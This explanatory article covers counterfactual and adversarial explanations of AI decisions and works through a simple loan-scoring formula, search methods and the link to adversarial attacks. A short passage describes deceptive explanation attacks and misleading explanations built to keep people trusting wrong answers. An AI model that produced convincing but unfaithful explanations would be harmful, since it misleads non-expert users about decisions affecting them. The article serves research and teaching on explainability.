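# Counterfactual and adversarial explanations of AI decisions: accuracy and usefulness to non-experts

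## What are counterfactual and adversarial explanations?

A counterfactual explanation of an AI decision describes what would have had to be different about a case for the model to reach another decision, such as "if your debt had been lower, the bank would have approved your loan". To produce an adversarial explanation, researchers look for a small change to an input, often a photograph, that flips the model's output, and then show that change to a person as evidence of what the model responds to. Both belong to explainable AI, the branch of machine-learning research that tries to make models' outputs understandable to people. The standard examples are lending, medical diagnosis and university admissions, where the people who receive the decisions seldom know how the models work.

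### A refused loan

Suppose a bank scores applicants with one line of arithmetic, with income and debt both in thousands:

score = 0.04 × income − 0.06 × debt

The model approves the loan if the score is at least 1. One applicant has an income of 40 and a debt of 15. Income adds 1.6 to the score and debt subtracts 0.9, so the score is 0.7 and the model refuses the loan. A counterfactual explanation for this applicant would be, "If your debt had been 10 instead of 15, the bank would have approved your loan." Income would still add 1.6, but debt would subtract only 0.6, and the score would be 1.0, which is just enough.

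The bank's formula is a classifier, a model that assigns an input to one of several classes, here "approve" and "reject". Income and debt are its features, the facts about a case that the model takes in. If every possible applicant were a dot on a graph, with income along the bottom and debt up the side, a straight line would separate approvals from rejections. That line is the decision boundary, the set of inputs at which the output changes from one class to another. The counterfactual lowers the applicant's debt by 5 thousand, which moves the dot straight down to the line. Real classifiers may have thousands of features and curved boundaries that nobody can draw, but a counterfactual still moves the input from one side to the other.

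Anyone can check the explanation without seeing the formula by entering an income of 40 and a debt of 10 and reading the output. In *Explaining Explanations in AI*, Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter (2019) distinguish transparency, which concerns how a model works internally, from after-the-fact ("post hoc") explanation, which concerns how the model behaved. Counterfactuals are post hoc explanations.

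Lists of feature weights are probably the main rival to counterfactual explanations. Popular methods such as SHAP and LIME give each feature a number for its share in a prediction. For the refused applicant, such a list might read "income +1.6, debt −0.9". Fernández-Loría, Provost and Han (2020) point out in *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems* that an applicant who learns that income and loan amount weighed most in a refusal still cannot tell whether changing one of them would be enough, whether both would have to change, or whether even that would fail. The example list has the same problem because it leaves out the threshold of 1.

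They also show that a feature can have a large weight but make no difference to the decision. This can happen with the loan formula. A poorer applicant, with an income of 20 and a debt of 10, scores 0.2. The debt lowers the score by 0.6, but paying it all off would raise the score only to 0.8, and the bank would still refuse the loan.

Weights have a further weakness in complicated models, where they usually describe a simplified copy of the model that is accurate only near the case being explained. Mittelstadt and colleagues compare such copies to Newtonian physics, which works well for everyday engineering but fails at very large and very small scales. An expert who knows where the copy stops being reliable can use it to answer more "what if" questions than they could with any single counterfactual. A lay reader who doesn't know this may be misled. Weights still have an advantage, because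 the list shows that income matters and the counterfactual about debt omits it.

A causal statement, such as "The bank refused your loan because your debt is 15," is closer in form to a counterfactual. It identifies a feature but doesn't show how much lower the debt would have had to be for the bank to approve the loan. Warren, Keane and Byrne (2022), in *Features of Explainability*, compared the two forms in an experiment with an app that predicts whether a driver is over the alcohol limit. Some participants read that John was over the limit because he drank 5 units, others that he would have been under it if he had drunk 3 units instead of 5. The researchers expected the counterfactual to help more because it makes people consider two possibilities at once. They cite eye-tracking studies in which people looked at one picture on the screen when they heard a causal assertion, but at several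 when they heard a counterfactual.

### Where the idea came from

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) made counterfactual explanations popular with *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, written during a dispute over whether European data-protection law gives people a right to an explanation. They started from three things a person receiving an explanation might want: to understand why the decision was made, to have grounds for contesting it, and to know what to change to get a better result next time. They argued that none of these requires looking inside the model. That matters because a modern model can contain millions of interlinked variables, which hardly anyone could explain to a layperson.

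In the general definition of a counterfactual explanation, a model returned a certain output because some features had certain values. If those features had had other values and everything else had stayed the same, the model would have returned a different output. Ideally, the changed values differ as little as possible from the real ones. This is the "closest possible world", an idea that *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples* (Freiesleben, 2020) traces to the philosophers David Lewis and Robert Stalnaker, who used it to say when an "if it had been" sentence is true.

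Wachter and colleagues point out that a counterfactual explanation describes what a model's output depends on, and that the model may be wrong about the world. They give the example of somebody who believes a person is trustworthy because that person is a Capricorn. The star sign explains the belief even if the belief is unfounded. Similarly, "with a debt of 10 the bank would have approved your loan" is true of the bank's formula even if debt does not predict who repays.

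A counterfactual that serves one of the three aims may not serve another. "If you had been ten years younger, the bank would have approved your loan" would help someone who wants to contest the decision, but not someone who wants to know what they could change to get approved. For this reason, Wachter and colleagues recommended giving people several different counterfactuals rather than only the closest one.

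In 2014, before Wachter and colleagues, David Martens and Foster Provost published a method that explained why a classifier had labelled a web page as, for example, adult content by finding the words whose removal would change the label. Wachter and colleagues acknowledged this work but thought it applied only to documents. Fernández-Loría and colleagues, including Provost, argue that this is wrong and extend the method to features of any kind.

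A second line of support came from psychology and philosophy. Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed more than 250 publications on how people explain things to each other and complained that AI researchers had mostly relied on their own intuitions about what a good explanation is. His best-known conclusion is that explanations are contrastive, meaning that people ask why something happened rather than something else they had in mind. Following the philosopher Peter Lipton, he calls what happened the fact and the alternative the foil. In his example, "Because she was hot" is a good answer to "Why did Elizabeth open the door?" if the foil is leaving the door shut, but a bad one if the foil is switching on the air conditioning, since being hot would explain that just as well.

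A contrastive answer can also be much shorter than a full one. In another of Miller's examples, a program sorts pictures of small creatures into spiders, beetles, bees and flies. An explanation of why it labelled one a beetle rather than a spider only needs to mention the creature's six legs, and can leave out wings, eyes and stingers.

The refused applicant's foil is presumably approval. Counterfactual explanations fit this kind of question well, because they name the missing outcome and a change that would have produced it. They fit other contrasts less well. *Contrastive Explanation* (2018) distinguishes "why this rather than that?" from the question of why an algorithm gave different outputs on different occasions. An applicant who asks "why did you refuse me when you approved my neighbour?" is asking about two real cases, so an explanation based on a hypothetical debt of 10 may not satisfy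 them. Miller also reports that the philosophers Jeroen Van Bouwel and Erik Weber disagree with the general claim, because they think some why-questions have no foil and come from curiosity about how a fact fits into the world. Miller's evidence concerns people explaining things to each other. It gives a reason to expect that counterfactuals from software will help, but experiments have to test this.

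### Two meanings of "adversarial explanation"

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly, often imperceptibly, so that the model gets it wrong. Adversarial examples began as a security problem. In one well-known case, researchers 3D-printed a turtle that an image classifier labelled as a rifle. Freiesleben names papers by Christian Szegedy and colleagues (2014) and Ian Goodfellow and colleagues (2015) as milestones. He also gives a lending example, in which an applicant claims two more pets on the online form than the household has, and the model approves the loan. Finding such an alteration takes nearly the same computation as finding a counterfactual, and Wachter and colleagues described one standard kind of adversarial example as "a counterfactual by a different name".

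The phrase "adversarial explanation" has two uses with little in common. In *Adversarial Explanations for Understanding Image Classification Decisions and Improved Neural Network Robustness*, Woods, Chen and Teuscher (2019) use it to mean an adversarial example, an image altered to change a classifier's output, that helps explain the classifier's decision. Image classifiers are usually explained with heatmaps that mark the regions the model relied on, but they found these too coarse, showing little more than a silhouette. They trained networks that were hard to fool, so that an alteration large enough to change the output tended to be visible and informative. In one example, the network had failed to recognise a tabby cat in a photograph. Altering the photograph to push the network towards "tabby cat" showed that the stripes and whiskers in the original had too little contrast. They suggest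 that a doctor could similarly compare a chest X-ray with a version altered just enough for the network to stop reporting a nodule.

In *When AI Persuades*, Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026) use a similar term, "adversarial explanation attack", for a way of deceiving the reader. The attacker changes only the explanation, leaving the model, the input and the answer alone, so that people keep trusting a wrong answer. Their hypothetical examples include a financial assistant whose explanations pass through software that an attacker controls. In *How do I fool you?*, Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019) built misleading explanations of opaque models and found in a study with domain experts that these could manipulate trust.

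"Deceptive explanation" is a better name for this, and "adversarial explanation" can then refer to cases like the altered cat. A deceptive explanation can also be counterfactual. Fan and colleagues list counterfactual reasoning among the styles an attacker can choose.

### True, instructive, or merely liked

Suppose the bank's letter had read: "With a debt of 12, the bank would have approved your loan." This is as clear as the correct version and more welcome, since the applicant would have less to pay off, but it is false because the score would be 0.88. We can judge an explanation by whether it is true of the model, whether the reader learns from it, and whether the reader likes or trusts it. An explanation can do well on any one of these and badly on the others.

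Fidelity, which many papers call "faithfulness", is how true an explanation is to the model. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, complain that researchers often confuse fidelity with how convincing an explanation is. They describe a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and believes that the accompanying explanation reflects the model's reasoning. An explanation that is convincing but untrue may be the worst case. Readers cannot judge fidelity by inspecting the explanation, because "if they understood the model, interpretation would be unnecessary". The applicant cannot tell from the letter whether the right figure is 12 or 10, so somebody has to run the model to check.

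*A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025) distinguishes understanding an explanation from understanding how the model behaves, and warns against treating the first as proof of the second. Our applicant may understand the sentence about a debt of 10 but be unable to predict that the bank would approve someone with an income of 50 and a debt of 15 (a score of 1.1). Researchers therefore often use a simulation test, in which people predict the model's output on new inputs.

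People's ratings of an explanation are a poor substitute for such a test. In *Beyond Satisfaction*, Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) had 189 people practise choosing the best age to start claiming US Social Security benefits. One group got useful explanations, another got text that looked like an explanation but contained nothing new, and a third got none. The useful explanations led to better choices in a later test than the empty ones did, but people rated the two as equally satisfying. In a study by Fan and colleagues, over 200 people reported nearly the same trust in persuasive explanations of wrong answers as in ordinary explanations of right ones.

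Good performance by users does not show that an explanation is faithful either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon make better decisions, because they would learn to distrust answers explained by punctuation marks, but every explanation would be a false account of what the model had relied on.

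Miller suggests one reason why the three differ. The person asking for an explanation usually wants to understand, while whoever gives it may want to be trusted, and a convincing account can earn more trust than the true cause.

### Who counts as a non-expert

Loan applicants and patients are clearly non-experts, but doctors, judges and other professionals are less clearly so. *Actionable AI* (2025) classes doctors as domain experts, who can interpret a model's reasoning from its variables, and patients as non-experts. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) describes domain experts as people who know their own field deeply but know little or nothing about machine learning.

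That second description matters more for judging an explanation of a model. A doctor can see that a counterfactual patient makes no medical sense, but is no better able than the patient to tell whether the model would really have changed its output. Legal scholars are in a similar position. *The explanation dialogues* (2025) showed them explanations of automated decisions and asked, among other things, how well they understood the explanations and how much they trusted them. "Non-expert" here therefore means anyone without training in machine learning, whatever else they know. But Jacovi and Goldberg cite work in which experts, too, trusted explanations more than they should have.

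Instead of these people, many experiments recruit crowd workers, who are paid to take part online. Shymanski and colleagues chose Social Security partly because almost no crowd workers know the subject well, so everyone starts at about the same level. This makes the comparison cleaner, but crowd workers have no loan or diagnosis of their own at stake, and they may read an explanation less carefully or less hopefully than an applicant whom the bank has just refused.

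## How is a counterfactual explanation computed?

A counterfactual explanation starts with a search through changed versions of the refused case. This search could be done by hand for the bank's formula, but for a network with millions of internal numbers it needs a rule for comparing candidates. Most methods build on the rule in Wachter and colleagues' 2017 paper.

### The Wachter objective

Wachter and colleagues look for the changed input x′ that makes this total as small as possible:

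λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

The original case is x, an applicant with an income of 40 and a debt of 15, and x′ is a candidate counterfactual. The model's score for the candidate is f(x′), and y′ is the score we want, which is 1 in the bank example. The first part of the total measures how far the candidate is from approval. The second part, d(x, x′), is the distance between the candidate and the real applicant. The number λ (lambda) sets how much weight the first part gets relative to the second.

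Training a neural network means adjusting its internal weights step by step until its outputs fit the data. Wachter and colleagues hold the weights fixed and use the same software to adjust the input instead. At each step, the software calculates the gradient, which shows how a tiny change in each feature would alter the total, and then changes the candidate slightly in the direction that lowers the total.

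To measure distance, they divide the change in each feature by that feature's median absolute deviation (MAD) and add up the results:

d(x, x′) = |change in income| ÷ MAD of income + |change in debt| ÷ MAD of debt

The MAD describes how much a feature usually varies. For income, it is the median gap between each applicant's income and the median income of all applicants. Suppose the MAD is 12 for income and 3 for debt. Raising the applicant's income by 7.5 is then a change of 7.5 ÷ 12, or about 0.63 MADs, while cutting the debt by 5 is a change of 5 ÷ 3, or about 1.67 MADs. Both changes bring the score to exactly 1, but the income change is much smaller when measured in MADs.

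The search starts with a small λ and raises it. With λ at 3, the best candidate is the unchanged applicant, because no gain in score outweighs the distance it requires. With λ at 10, the search raises income by 4.9 and the score reaches 0.896. With λ at 100, the income increase is 7.24 and the score is 0.990, and at 1,000 they are 7.47 and 0.999. The score never quite reaches 1, because closing the last small gap would always increase the distance penalty by more than it reduced the score penalty.

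Wachter and colleagues stop the search once the output is "sufficiently close" to the target. In one example, they set a target of 0.5 for a network that estimates diabetes risk and reported counterfactuals that scored 0.51. Such a gap matters little for a risk score, but the bank would still refuse somebody who scores 0.999. A simple remedy is to aim slightly past the threshold. With a target of 1.01 and λ at 200, the search raises income by 7.62, which brings the score to 1.005 and changes the bank's decision.

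This method needs the model's gradients, which the owner of a neural network can easily calculate. An outsider who can only submit inputs and read outputs has to estimate them by nudging each feature up and down, which takes two runs of the model per feature at every step. The method is not guaranteed to find the closest counterfactual, or even a valid one. On a complicated model, the search can stop at a point that is better than those nearby but not the best overall, so Wachter and colleagues run it from several random starting points and keep the best result.

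### One refusal, many counterfactuals

The refused applicant has at least three natural counterfactuals, and the bank's formula gives each of them a score of 1.

| Change | New income | New debt | Straight-line distance | Distance divided by MAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debt −5 | 40 | 10 | 5.00 | 1.67 |
| Income +7.5 | 47.5 | 15 | 7.50 | 0.63 |
| Income +2.31 and debt −3.46 | 42.31 | 11.54 | 4.16 | 1.35 |

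The last row is the shortest route to the decision boundary on the graph of income and debt. When the score is a weighted sum, this route can be calculated without a search. *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples* (Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues, 2021) gives the formula, in which the missing score is divided by the sum of the squared weights and the result is multiplied by each weight. The missing score is 0.3 and the squared weights add up to 0.0016 + 0.0036 = 0.0052, so the multiplier is about 57.7. Multiplying it by 0.04 gives income +2.31, and multiplying it by −0.06 gives debt −3.46. One well-known attack on image classifiers repeats this calculation at every step.

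Minimising straight-line distance favours small changes to every feature, while minimising the distance in the last column favours a large change to one feature, because that distance adds up the changes without squaring them. Changing income by one unit of that distance raises the score by 0.48 points, compared with only 0.18 for debt, so the closest counterfactual changes only income. Explanations that change few features are easier to read, which is one reason Wachter and colleagues prefer this measure.

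If the bank allows only one feature to change and measures the change in thousands, the smallest change that reverses the decision is to the debt. If it divides each change by the feature's MAD, the smallest is to the income. Both explanations are true of the same model, applicant and decision. Which one the applicant sees depends on how the person who wrote the software chose to measure distance.

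Wachter and colleagues show the same effect in a small neural network that predicts law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grade average and entrance-exam score. The network predicted below-average results for one white student with a grade average of 2.7 and an exam score of 18.3. The researchers asked what would have made the prediction average.

| Distance measure | Grade average | Exam score |
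|---|---|---|
| Straight-line, raw units | 8.4 | 20.6 |
| Straight-line, adjusted for each feature's spread | 2.9 | 34.1 |
| Sum of changes divided by MAD | 2.7 | 34.9 |

No student can have a grade average of 8.4. The raw measure produced it because grade averages span only a few points, so even an impossibly large change in them is small compared with a change in exam scores. The free search also gave this student a race of −1.0, on a scale where 0 means white and 1 means black. To avoid such values, Wachter and colleagues ran the search once with race fixed at 0 and once with race fixed at 1, and kept the closer answer.

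For the two black students in their sample, all three measures then gave counterfactuals that changed the student's race to white. This is good evidence that the network relied on race. The white students' counterfactuals did not change race, although they came from the same network. Wachter and colleagues therefore warn that a feature's absence from a counterfactual doesn't show that the model ignored it.

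Dividing by the MAD is a sensible default, but the MAD measures how much people differ, not how hard it is for one person to change. Incomes vary widely among applicants, so a raise of 7.5 thousand counts as a small change. Our applicant may find getting that raise far harder than paying off 5 thousand of debt.

### Several counterfactuals at once

A lender could get around this by sending several counterfactuals. Restarting the search from random points sometimes yields different ones, but it may keep yielding the same one. *Explaining Machine Learning Classifiers through Diverse Counterfactual Explanations* (Mothilal, Sharma and Tan, 2019) introduced DiCE, which searches for a whole set together and rewards variety within it. It minimizes the average miss plus the average distance from the original case, minus a diversity score.

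For a set of two, the diversity score is 1 − 1 ÷ (1 + D)², where D is the distance between the two counterfactuals. DiCE averages the distance over the features instead of adding it up. For "income +7.5" and "debt −5", D is about 1.15 and the diversity score is 0.78. For "income +7.5" and "income +8", which are nearly the same advice, the score is 0.04. For larger sets, the score is the determinant of a table of pairwise similarities, each equal to 1 ÷ (1 + D), and it is zero when two counterfactuals are identical.

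Mothilal and colleagues also changed how the search measures the gap between the model's output and the target. If the model outputs a probability of approval and the target is 1, a squared loss keeps pushing the output towards 1 long after the decision has flipped, which makes the change larger than it needs to be. DiCE uses a "hinge" loss, which falls to zero once the candidate is past the threshold by a set margin. After the search, DiCE resets slightly changed numerical features to their original values, one at a time, for as long as the decision stays flipped. Users can also lock features or set limits, such as a maximum income.

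This version of DiCE needs gradients and, like the Wachter search, is not guaranteed to succeed; it stops after 5,000 steps regardless. In tests on four datasets, almost all of its counterfactuals were valid, even when Mothilal and colleagues asked for ten per person, but they were further from the original cases than those of methods that ignored variety. For one defendant whom a model would have refused bail, one counterfactual changed the charge to a lesser offence and another changed the defendant's race. The change of race is useless as advice, but it might be very useful to a lawyer.

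### Staying close to real cases

A valid counterfactual can still describe an unrealistic case. Van Looveren and Klaise (2019), in *Interpretable Counterfactual Explanations Guided by Prototypes*, give the example of a house that a model values below £500,000. Adding bedrooms without adding floor space may raise the valuation above £500,000, but the result doesn't resemble the other houses above that value, which are also larger.

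Their remedy is to pull the search towards a typical case of the target class, called a prototype. They first use the model to classify a sample of cases. An encoder, a network that compresses each case into a short list of numbers, then places similar cases near each other. The prototype of a class is the average of the few members nearest to the case being explained. The total that the search minimises then includes the distance from the candidate to the nearest prototype of another class. Where no encoder is available, a real case from the sample can serve as the prototype.

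Suppose the typical approved applicant near ours has an income of 55 and a debt of 8. A search that moved straight towards that applicant would cross the boundary at an income of about 44.4 and a debt of about 12.9, changing both features when changing one would have been enough. Van Looveren and Klaise report this trade-off in their tests on images of handwritten digits. Without a prototype, the search changed a few pixels of a 5 until the classifier labelled it a 3, but it still looked like a 5. With a prototype, the search changed more of the image and produced a recognisable 6.

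The method needs a sample of data but no access to the model's internals. It can also be much faster for people without that access. Estimating the gradients for a single step on one of these small images, 28 pixels square, takes 1,568 runs of the model. The prototype already supplies a direction, so the search can skip the estimate and run the model once per step to check whether the output has flipped. The pull toward the prototype makes a plausible result more likely, but it doesn't guarantee that the result is plausible or that it is the closest counterfactual.

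Another approach is to build counterfactuals only from values that occur in real cases. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *T-COL*, point out that methods which treat every feature as continuous can produce impossible values, such as half a master's degree. T-COL picks suitable cases from the target class, combines some of their values with the original applicant's, and runs the model on the result. It favours cases and combinations that fit the user's general preference, such as focusing on a few things or copying what has worked for similar people. Each value is realistic, but the combination may not be. T-COL also can't suggest a smaller change that would have worked if nobody in the data has the value it requires.

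### Changes a person can make

*Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification* (Ustun, Spangher and Liu, 2018) presents a method that searches only among changes a person could carry out. It excludes, for example, becoming younger or going from five credit cards to four and a half. The method works for linear classifiers, which, like the bank's, compare a weighted sum with a threshold.

One method lists the allowed changes for each feature and gives each change a penalty. Age and place of birth have no allowed changes, and a yes-or-no feature such as holding a doctorate can change only from no to yes. The method then picks at most one change per feature so that the score reaches the threshold with the lowest total penalty. This is an integer program, a problem whose choices are separate options rather than points on a sliding scale, and standard software solves it exactly. In the reported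 experiments, this took less than a tenth of a second.

One method outputs a "flipset", a list of alternative changes, each of which would be enough to reverse the decision. In an example for a refused borrower, the options include cutting the number of credit cards from 5 to 3, or opening both a savings account and a retirement account.

The exact solution can also show that no allowed change would work, whereas a solution may still exist when a gradient search finds nothing. For example, the bank would refuse the poorer applicant from the first section even without any debt. If the bank treats income as fixed, the software proves that this person has no way to get the loan. However, the proof depends on the list of allowed changes, and someone has to decide whether this applicant could earn more. The method also needs the model's exact weights and doesn't work for curved boundaries.

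### Searching tree ensembles exactly

Many models for tables of data are tree ensembles. A decision tree applies a series of tests, such as whether income is above 45 or debt is above 12, until it reaches an answer. An ensemble combines the answers of many trees, often a hundred or more. Gradients are useless here because a small change in income usually changes none of the trees' answers, but one extra pound that crosses a threshold can change several at once.

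The thresholds make a different kind of search possible. If no tree has an income threshold between 45 and 48, changing an applicant's income from 46 to 47 can't change the ensemble's output. The space of possible applicants therefore divides into boxes, and the output is constant within each box. The closest counterfactual is the nearest point of the nearest box with the other output, so the search is over a finite, though enormous, number of boxes. Parmentier and Vidal (2021), in *Optimal Counterfactual Explanations in Tree Ensembles*, wrote this search as an integer program with some continuous variables, and included limits to keep the changes possible and plausible. The solver returns a counterfactual and a proof that no closer one exists. The method needs a full copy of every tree.

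Exact search matters because quicker methods can return counterfactuals that are much farther away than necessary, or none at all. *Counterfactual Maps* (Khouna, Ferry and Vidal, 2026) compared several of these methods with the true optimum on forests of 100 trees. A version of DiCE that samples candidates at random, and so needs no gradients, found no valid counterfactual for between 1% and 17% of cases, depending on the dataset. Those it found were on average up to 4.8 times as far away as necessary. At that rate, our applicant might read that they needed 36 thousand more in income when 7.5 thousand would have been enough. An older method that examines one tree at a time failed for between 41% and 93% of cases. Such errors can also be unfair, since the same software gives some people nearly minimal advice and others needlessly hard advice.

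Khouna and colleagues also made exact search fast enough for interactive use. They convert the forest once into a list of non-overlapping boxes and index the boxes by position, so that each later search can skip most of them. A query then takes milliseconds. Preparation took from less than a second to about nine minutes for forests of 100 trees, and nearly two hours for one with 1,000 deeper trees. A variant that lists only the first million boxes cut the two hours to three minutes and still proved that every answer in the tests was the closest.

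But the closest counterfactual is often unrealistic. In *Optimal Counterfactual Search in Tree Ensembles*, Khouna, Emine and colleagues (2026) ran optimal counterfactuals for ten datasets through an outlier detector set to accept 90% of the real training cases. Without a plausibility requirement, the share that passed ranged from 18% on measurements of wheat seeds to 96% on census data. When they made passing the detector a condition of the search, every counterfactual passed, but the counterfactuals were farther from the original cases and took longer to find. The median search with their fastest method took between 9 and 43 seconds, up from between 1 and 12.

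### Ranges instead of points

All these methods return a single point, usually right on the decision boundary. If our applicant reads "income 47.5" and reaches 47.4, the bank refuses again. With the bank's formula, any income above 47.5 clearly also works, but in a tree ensemble, an income of 49 might fall into another box where the answer is "reject".

A range counterfactual gives an interval for each feature, and the model approves every combination of values within those intervals. Together, the intervals form a box. FACET, a system for tree ensembles, returns the box instead of one point on its edge. *Finding Regions of Counterfactual Explanations via Robust Optimization* (2023) describes a more general method for trees, ensembles and neural networks. The user sets the size of the region, and the software finds the nearest centre for which the model approves every point in a region of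 that size.

It does this by alternating between two searches. The first picks a centre, and the second looks for a point in the surrounding region that the model would still reject. If the second search finds one, the first picks a new centre that takes this point into account. The process ends when no rejected point is left in the region.

Suppose our applicant wants a margin of 1 thousand either way on both income and debt. The worst point in the region has 1 less income and 1 more debt than the centre, which lowers the score by 0.04 + 0.06 = 0.10. The centre must therefore score 1.10 for the worst point to reach 1. If only income changes, the centre is an income of 50 with a debt of 15, and the explanation would be, "With an income between 49 and 51 and a debt between 14 and 16, the bank would have approved your loan." The margin raises the required income at the centre from 47.5 to 50.

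An exact method of this kind guarantees validity across the whole region rather than at a single point, but it needs full access to the model. Experiments with people are needed to test whether ranges also help readers.

### Images

On a photograph, the Wachter search tends to find an adversarial example, because it looks for the closest image that changes the decision, and the closest images differ from the original by too little to see. Wachter and colleagues recognised this in 2017 and wrote that a counterfactual must come from a "possible world" as well as a near one. They thought researchers would first need a better description of what natural images look like.

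Some methods search for counterfactuals using a generative model, which learns from many images to turn a short list of numbers, called a code, into a realistic picture. A companion network turns pictures back into codes. Pawelczyk and colleagues describe two methods that search among codes instead of pixels, one designed to explain decisions and the other to attack classifiers, and show that the two have the same objective if they use the same generator. The software converts the original image into its code, then tries other codes at increasing distances from it, turning each into a picture and running the classifier on it until the output changes. The same procedure works for tables of data, such as applicants' records, with a generator that produces realistic records.

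This method requires a generator trained on similar images, but no access to the classifier beyond the ability to run it. Validity is easy to establish because the classifier has been run on the final picture. However, the change is minimal only in the generator's code for the image, and a small change to that code can alter many things in the picture at once. The generator may also reproduce the original imperfectly, so some visible differences may have nothing to do with the decision.

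A more serious problem is that the search can find only images that the generator can produce. For example, a chest X-ray classifier may have learned to rely on a label that one hospital prints in the corner of its images. If the generator learned from X-rays without labels, no counterfactual will add or remove one. The explanations will show changes in the lungs, and a doctor may conclude that the classifier relies only on the lungs. Woods and colleagues avoided this limit by altering pixels directly, but their method needs a specially trained network, so it can't explain a classifier that is already in use.

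### Text

Words can't change by small amounts, so methods that search for counterfactual texts try edits to whole words. Martens and Provost's method only deletes words. Newer methods use a language model to rewrite the text, so they can also add and replace words.

*Iterative Feedback-driven Counterfactual Example Refinement* (Wang, Wang and Feldhus, 2026) describes iFlip, a recent method that uses two models, the one being explained and a language model that edits the text. The editor receives the text, its current label and the desired label, and writes a slightly changed version. The explained model then classifies that version. If the label has flipped, iFlip stops and returns the edited text. Otherwise the editor tries again using feedback, such as the explained model's confidence, a list of the words that mattered most, or a written critique, until it succeeds or runs out of attempts.

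Wang and colleagues tested iFlip mainly on BERT, an older and much smaller language model often used to classify text. iFlip changed the topic that BERT assigned to a news article in 90% of cases when Llama 3.3 70B was the editor and received written critiques as feedback. The same editor succeeded in 42% of cases when it had a single attempt. iFlip succeeded on over 99% of film reviews. The hardest task was judging whether one sentence follows from another, where iFlip succeeded in 57% or 68% of cases, depending on which sentence the editor could change.

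The gain seems to come mostly from making repeated attempts and checking each one against the model being explained. In a test on news articles with a smaller editor, repeated attempts without feedback flipped 74% of labels. Pointing the editor to the most important words raised this to 80%, but pointing it to random words raised it to 79%. Stopping at the first success also helped, because further rewriting sometimes undid the flip.

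Every text that iFlip returns as a success is valid, since the explained model has just classified it, and the method needs little more than the ability to run that model. But it doesn't guarantee a minimal edit. The editors often rephrased whole sentences when changing a few words might have been enough, and on the news articles the rewritten texts were less similar to the originals than texts produced in a single attempt. If an editor changes twelve words and the label flips, the reader can't tell which of the twelve mattered. Like an image generator, the editor also limits the search. It tends to write fluent, sensible sentences, so the search is unlikely to reveal that the classifier responds to a spelling mistake or a stray punctuation mark.

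### Choosing which one to show

No method is best on every criterion. Stefanowski (2026), in *Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data*, notes that even very similar methods can return considerably different counterfactuals, and that the usual criteria often conflict. Stefanowski's group therefore runs several methods on the same case and pools the results. They discard any counterfactual that another one matches or beats on every criterion, then pick the one nearest to an imaginary counterfactual with the best value on each criterion.

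This no longer depends on a single method, but it still depends on how we measure distance. Suppose the criteria for our applicant are the number of features changed and the straight-line distance. "Income +7.5" is eliminated, because "debt −5" also changes one feature and is closer. If the bank instead divides each change by that feature's MAD, "income +7.5" beats both others and is the only one left.

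## How does an adversarial example differ from a counterfactual explanation?

A program that attacks the bank's loan formula and one that explains it can return the same altered applicant, so you can't tell from the result alone whether it was computed to cheat the bank or to help the applicant. DeepFool, a well-known attack on image classifiers, moves an input to the decision boundary by the shortest straight route. For our refused applicant, this gives the straight-line counterfactual found earlier, with 2.31 thousand more income and 3.46 thousand less debt.

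### When the two calculations agree

The Wachter search stops slightly short of the boundary, and Pawelczyk and colleagues worked out how far short. In their version, λ is the weight on the distance instead of on the score, and the distance is the squared straight-line distance. For a model that adds up weighted features, the search then changes each feature by

missing score × the feature's weight ÷ (λ + sum of squared weights)

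DeepFool's step is the same formula without λ. The bank's squared weights add up to 0.0052, so with λ at 0.0052 the search covers half the distance to the boundary. With λ at 0.0001 it covers 98% and the score reaches 0.994. The two results converge as λ shrinks to zero. Pawelczyk and colleagues print a formula for the λ that gives an exact match, but it doesn't follow from their solution and gives a negative number for the bank's model. A second standard attack, by Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner, minimizes the distance plus a penalty that disappears once the output flips. With the right balance between the two, it also arrives at the same applicant.

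This agreement depends on measuring distance in a straight line and letting every feature change. When distances are divided by the MAD, the closest counterfactual changes only income, so it differs from the example DeepFool returns.

Pawelczyk and colleagues also proved upper limits on how far apart a counterfactual and an adversarial example can be. For models with curved boundaries, they replaced the model near each case with a straight-line approximation. The limits are smaller for people who are already close to the boundary, but they can be very loose. For the loan formula and a small λ, the limit on the gap between the Wachter search and DeepFool works out at

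missing score × √S × (1/λ − 1/S)

where S is the sum of squared weights. With λ at 0.0001, this allows a gap of about 212 thousand, although the two results are really less than 0.1 thousand apart. For methods that search among a generator's codes, the limit is the sum of the two search distances multiplied by the most that the generator can stretch a small change in the code.

The measurements on real data are more informative. They cover neural networks and logistic regression, a weighted-sum model like the bank's, used to predict who earns more than $50,000 and which defendants should get bail. For each person with an unfavourable prediction, the changes that several methods would make were computed, and the methods' rankings of the features were compared. A rank correlation of 1 means that two methods ranked the features identically, and 0 means their rankings were unrelated.

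The average correlation between an explanation method and an attack was between 0.90 and 1.00 when both searched the raw features or both searched a generator's codes. For the neural networks, it was between 0.63 and 0.74 when one searched raw features and the other searched codes. So the similarity depended more on whether a method had to produce realistic people than on whether it was designed to explain or to attack.

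### Freiesleben's distinction

Wachter and colleagues thought that adversarial examples differ from counterfactual explanations in using unsuitable distance measures and often describing impossible cases. In a 2020 paper, Kieran Browne and Ben Swift replied that the two are mathematically the same and differ only in whether the features, such as debt or a single pixel, mean anything to people.

Freiesleben rejects both answers. Attackers sometimes want realistic inputs, because these are harder to notice, and they also attack models that use meaningful features such as income. His own definitions differ in two ways:

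- A counterfactual is the closest input for which the model gives a different output.
- An adversarial is any input within a chosen distance for which the model gives a different output and is wrong.

To show that a counterfactual need not be an adversarial example, he imagines a classifier that is always right. We could still search the pictures it labels a 9 for the one most similar to a handwritten 3, and we would find a picture of a real 9. That picture is a counterfactual, but this classifier has no adversarial examples because it never mislabels a picture.

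A model's decision can be wrong only if there is a true label, meaning a correct answer that doesn't depend on the model. Suppose the true label for the bank is whether the applicant would repay. The altered applicant, with an income of 42.31 and a debt of 11.54, is a counterfactual either way, but is also an adversarial example if people with those figures default.

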